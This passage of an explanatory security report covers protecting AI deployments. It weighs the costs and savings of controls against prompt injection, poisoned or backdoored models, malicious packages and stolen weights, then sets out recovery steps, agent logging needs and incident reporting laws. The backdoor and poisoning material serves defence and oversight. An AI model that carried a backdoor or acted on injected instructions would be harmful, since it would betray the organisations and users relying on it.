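| Poisoned or backdoored model | 0.2–2% × $1 million = $2,000–20,000 | 0.2–2% × $5 million = $10,000–100,000 | 0.2–2% × $2 billion = $4–40 million |
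| Stolen weights | None to steal | 1% × $500,000 = $5,000 | 0.5–5% × $2 billion = $10–100 million |

**The firm that rents a model** can't inspect the weights or the training data, so nearly all its options concern its own keys, software and permissions:

| Control | Yearly cost | What it reduces | Yearly saving if bought alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned and delayed updates | $5,000 | Malicious packages by 60% | $30,000 |
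| Short-lived keys with spending limits | $15,000 | Stolen credentials by 60% | $60,000 |
| Few permissions for the assistant | $20,000 | Prompt injection by 50% | $50,000 |
| Limits on outgoing connections | $45,000 | Malicious packages by 50%, prompt injection by 40%, stolen credentials by 10% | $75,000 |

Limits on outgoing connections cost $45,000 and save a total of $75,000 across three attacks. No single attack would justify the cost, since the largest saving is $40,000, from prompt injection.

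The firm should still buy the three cheaper controls first, because they save more per dollar. Those leave expected losses of $40,000 from stolen credentials, $20,000 from malicious packages and $50,000 from prompt injection. If the outgoing limits remove the same shares of what is left, they now save only $34,000 ($4,000 + $10,000 + $20,000), which is less than they cost. A firm should recalculate after each purchase, because adding up the savings in the last column of the table would hide this drop.

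The renting firm has little reason to spend money looking for backdoors. Its assistant's narrow permissions already limit what a backdoor could do, and the firm can keep a second provider ready in case it has to switch.

**The firm that fine-tunes an open model** faces larger losses from stolen credentials and malicious packages. With the same three controls in place, the outgoing limits would save it $48,000, so they are only just worth buying. Whatever the odds of a backdoor, the firm should check its models and datasets by confirming hashes, refusing unsafe file formats and reading the chat template, because these checks take little work and also catch ordinary malware. A fuller programme of scanning weights and reading training examples might cost $30,000 a year and halve the backdoor risk. It would pay for itself only if the yearly probability of a backdoor were above 1.2%.

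Where a firm gets its data can affect that probability. A 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues found that companies with less AI experience tended to rely more on public data. An inexperienced firm that fine-tunes on whatever it finds online should assume a higher probability than an experienced firm that uses its own records.

**The frontier developer** stands to lose most from the attacks whose probability is least certain. Suppose it can spend $5 million a year to keep the weights on a separate network and require two people to approve any transfer. If this cuts expected losses from weight theft by 30%, it saves between $3 million and $30 million a year, so preventing weight theft may not justify the spending by itself. But the same measures might also save $2 million by removing 40% of the loss from malicious packages, and $1 million by removing 25% of the loss from stolen credentials.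 The total saving would then be at least $6 million, enough to justify the spending without settling how likely weight theft is.

### Ordinary security first, or rare attacks early?

Researchers disagree about how much of a budget should go to attacks that have rarely or never been seen outside a laboratory. Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories in the US, stress ordinary security, because an intruder who gets into the machines seldom needs a mathematical attack on the model. One of their examples is torchtriton, a malicious package that was uploaded to PyPI in late 2022. It had the same name as a package that test versions of the machine learning framework PyTorch fetched from another index, and the installer downloaded PyPI's copy instead. The malware stole system details and files, and knowing how PyTorch trains a model would not have helped to stop it.

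Grosse and colleagues support this view with their finding that research on poisoning often assumes an attacker can alter a larger share of the training data than companies expose. However, they point out that some attacks need very little access, so companies still need defences against them.

Pustozerova and colleagues accept that sophisticated attacks on models are still rare, but they recommend early protection because the damage could be severe and could grow as agents gain more autonomy. California similarly requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they secure unreleased weights, whether or not anyone has tried to steal them.

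Each argument considers only how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do, but a budget depends on both. A common attack may do little damage, and a severe one may be too unlikely to matter. The evidence for putting ordinary security first is stronger because it comes from real incidents, but it is biased towards attacks that victims notice. The evidence for defending against rare attacks shows that they can work, but it is little help in estimating how many people will try them.

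The two sides of the budget also conflict less in practice than in principle, because strict control of publishing accounts and build systems stops both ordinary malware and intruders trying to edit training code or weights. They compete mainly over specialised measures, such as scanning for triggers or training on separate partitions. For the first two defenders above, ordinary controls should usually come first.

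An exception is anything that costs little now but can't be done later. A company can buy a better backdoor scanner next year, but it can't record then which documents went into this year's model. Hashes, source records and saved copies of earlier models are therefore worth keeping even if the company thinks poisoning is unlikely. A frontier developer should also start work on protecting its weights early, because a thief who copies them this year will still have them after security improves.

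### Recovering from each kind of attack

A recovery plan reduces the loss from an attack rather than the probability of one, so its value can go into the same formula. The recovery times below are rough estimates for an organisation that has prepared.

| Attack | What to do | Time needed | What recovery cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | Revoke it and check that it no longer works | Minutes | Data already read, money already spent |
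| Malicious package | Rebuild from a clean version, replace every secret the machine could reach | Hours to days | Use of the secrets before their replacement |
| Planted document or false memory | Delete it from the source, the search index and saved notes | Hours | Actions the assistant has already taken |
| Poisoned model | Return to a clean version or retrain | Hours for a small fine-tune, months for a frontier model | Wrong answers and harmful actions in the meantime |
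| Stolen weights | Close the route and warn those at risk | No recall is possible | The thief's copy |

How much retraining a poisoned model needs depends on when the poison went in. If it was in a fine-tuning dataset, the developer can return to the weights from before fine-tuning, remove the bad examples and repeat that stage. Poison in the pretraining data is much harder to remove, because developers usually mix their documents in random order. If 250 planted documents were spread evenly through a ten-week training run, the first would appear after about seven hours (1,680 hours ÷ 251), so even a copy saved at the end of the first week would have been trained on some of them. An early copy might have been trained on too few poisoned documents to acquire the backdoor, but the developer would have to test that.

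Until a clean model is ready, the company can switch to another model or take away the agent's ability to act. If the company knows the trigger, it can also block inputs containing it, although the model may respond to variants the filter misses. Further training on clean data may not work, given the mixed results described earlier. Rolling back to an earlier version helps only if that version predates the attack.

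After a model's weights are stolen, the owner can only limit the consequences. Anyone with the weights can look for jailbreaks and adversarial examples without querying the owner's service, then use them against it. The owner should therefore test its deployed model against attacks that use full knowledge of the weights, and rely more on filters and permissions that are not part of the stolen files. It should also consider whether the model memorised personal data or secrets, because the thief may be able to extract them.

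A company should copy the evidence before it restores anything, because a hurried reinstallation can erase logs, the current model file and the contents of an agent's memory. But staff should revoke a stolen key at once, since waiting gives the thief more time and revoking it doesn't erase the access logs.

### Records to keep before an incident

An agent may read a dozen documents, call several tools and hand part of the job to another agent before any harm occurs. A log of the user's request and the final answer would explain almost none of this. Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts to list the records that an investigation would need. They can be grouped by the questions an investigator would ask:

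| Question | Records that help to answer it |
|---|---|
| What did the agent read? | Everything in its context, the source and version of each outside document, reads from memory |
| Why did it act? | Messages exchanged with the user, the reasoning it wrote |
| What did it do? | Each tool call with its arguments and result, changes to memory, actions on the operating system |
| What could it have done? | Tools available, the autonomy its designers allowed, the boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts |
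| On whose behalf did it act? | The agent's identity, the chain of delegation, the tokens it used |
| Which other agents took part? | The planned and actual set of agents, the messages between them, the protocols they used |

The list records what the designers intended separately from what happened. An agent may have permission to use twenty tools but use only two, or it may need a person's approval for every payment and get it from somebody who clicked without reading. The record of the intended design shows how much damage was possible, and the record of events shows how the damage came about.

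If the agent can write to a file or a memory store, the company should save the contents. For a document that the agent can't change, a version number is enough, as long as the company keeps the old versions. Entries should also make sense to a person, so "clicked the approve button" is more useful than the position of the click on the screen.

Pustozerova and colleagues include authentication tokens among the data to log, which conflicts with the earlier advice to keep tokens out of logs. A company can instead record an identifier or a hash of each token, so that someone reading the log can see which token the agent used but can't use it themselves. Firms that rent a model may also have trouble logging its reasoning, because many providers hide it. They can ask the provider to keep the reasoning and release it after an incident.

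Storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a small firm. If an assistant has 10,000 conversations a day and each leaves 200 kilobytes of records, the firm must store 2 gigabytes a day, or 730 gigabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Privacy is a harder problem, because the records will contain personal data and European data protection law requires companies to collect no more than they need. Nobody yet knows how long companies should keep the records, although the EU's six-month minimum may be too short.

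Attackers can target the logs too, so the agent should be able to add to the separate copy recommended earlier but not edit it. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that somebody could attack a company just to force confidential details into an incident report. Companies are safer if they log a great deal internally and disclose only what each report requires. The list from Pustozerova and colleagues is based on expert judgment and is still preliminary, so companies should try it in a practice investigation before relying on it.

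To recover from a poisoned model, the company also needs records of each dataset's source and hash, which model each dataset went into, and who changed the training code, along with copies of the weights saved before each training stage.

### What companies must report

Many reporting laws apply only after an attack has caused serious harm. The EU's definition of a "serious incident", reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a compromised agent meets this definition only if it causes one of these harms. The flaw behind EchoLeak, for example, would not have qualified by itself.

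| Law or code | Who reports | What triggers a report | First report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk | A serious incident, including theft of weights | 2 to 15 days; 5 for theft of weights |
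| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products | An exploited flaw, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | 24 hours |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

The deadlines in the first row come from the European Commission's *Article 73*, which also allows an incomplete first report. Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules defining high-risk systems start only on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. Until then, Article 73 probably has little practical effect.

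The EU rule on serious incidents will affect recovery once it applies. After a serious incident, a provider must tell the authorities before it investigates in any way that alters the system and could obscure the cause. Retraining the model or overwriting a dataset might count. The rule does not require the provider to wait for permission. The EU's AI Office, which supervises some of these systems, can also order companies to retain data and documents, but this can't restore logs they have already deleted.

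The rules differ most on stolen weights. Under the EU code, developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach such as theft of weights, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts theft or alteration of weights as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or physical injury. New York's act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets the same condition, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. If a thief copied a frontier model, its developer might therefore have nothing to report under that part of either state's law until somebody was hurt.

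The required reports also differ in detail. California asks for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The EU code asks for the chain of events, the model's role and a root cause analysis. It also requires updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution (Future of Life Institute, 2025). A developer could complete the Californian report from memory, but would need good logs for the European one. New York's 24-hour rule is similar to California's, and developers may amend a report when they learn more (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

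The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to covering ordinary attacks on AI software, because an exploited flaw is enough to trigger its reporting duties. After the 24-hour warning, the maker must send a fuller notification within 72 hours, according to Kennedys' *Comparative overview of reporting requirements under EU data protection and cybersecurity laws*. A final report on an exploited flaw is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. A 2025 table by the law firm Taylor Wessing gives 11 September 2026 as the start date for these duties.

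A firm that only rents a model may have no duty under any of these rules, but data breach laws and its contracts can still require it to notify people. Under Article 73, the provider's 15-day deadline can start when the deployer (the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident, even if the provider hasn't heard of it. A provider should therefore require customers to report suspected incidents within a day or two, and give them an address that somebody checks at weekends.
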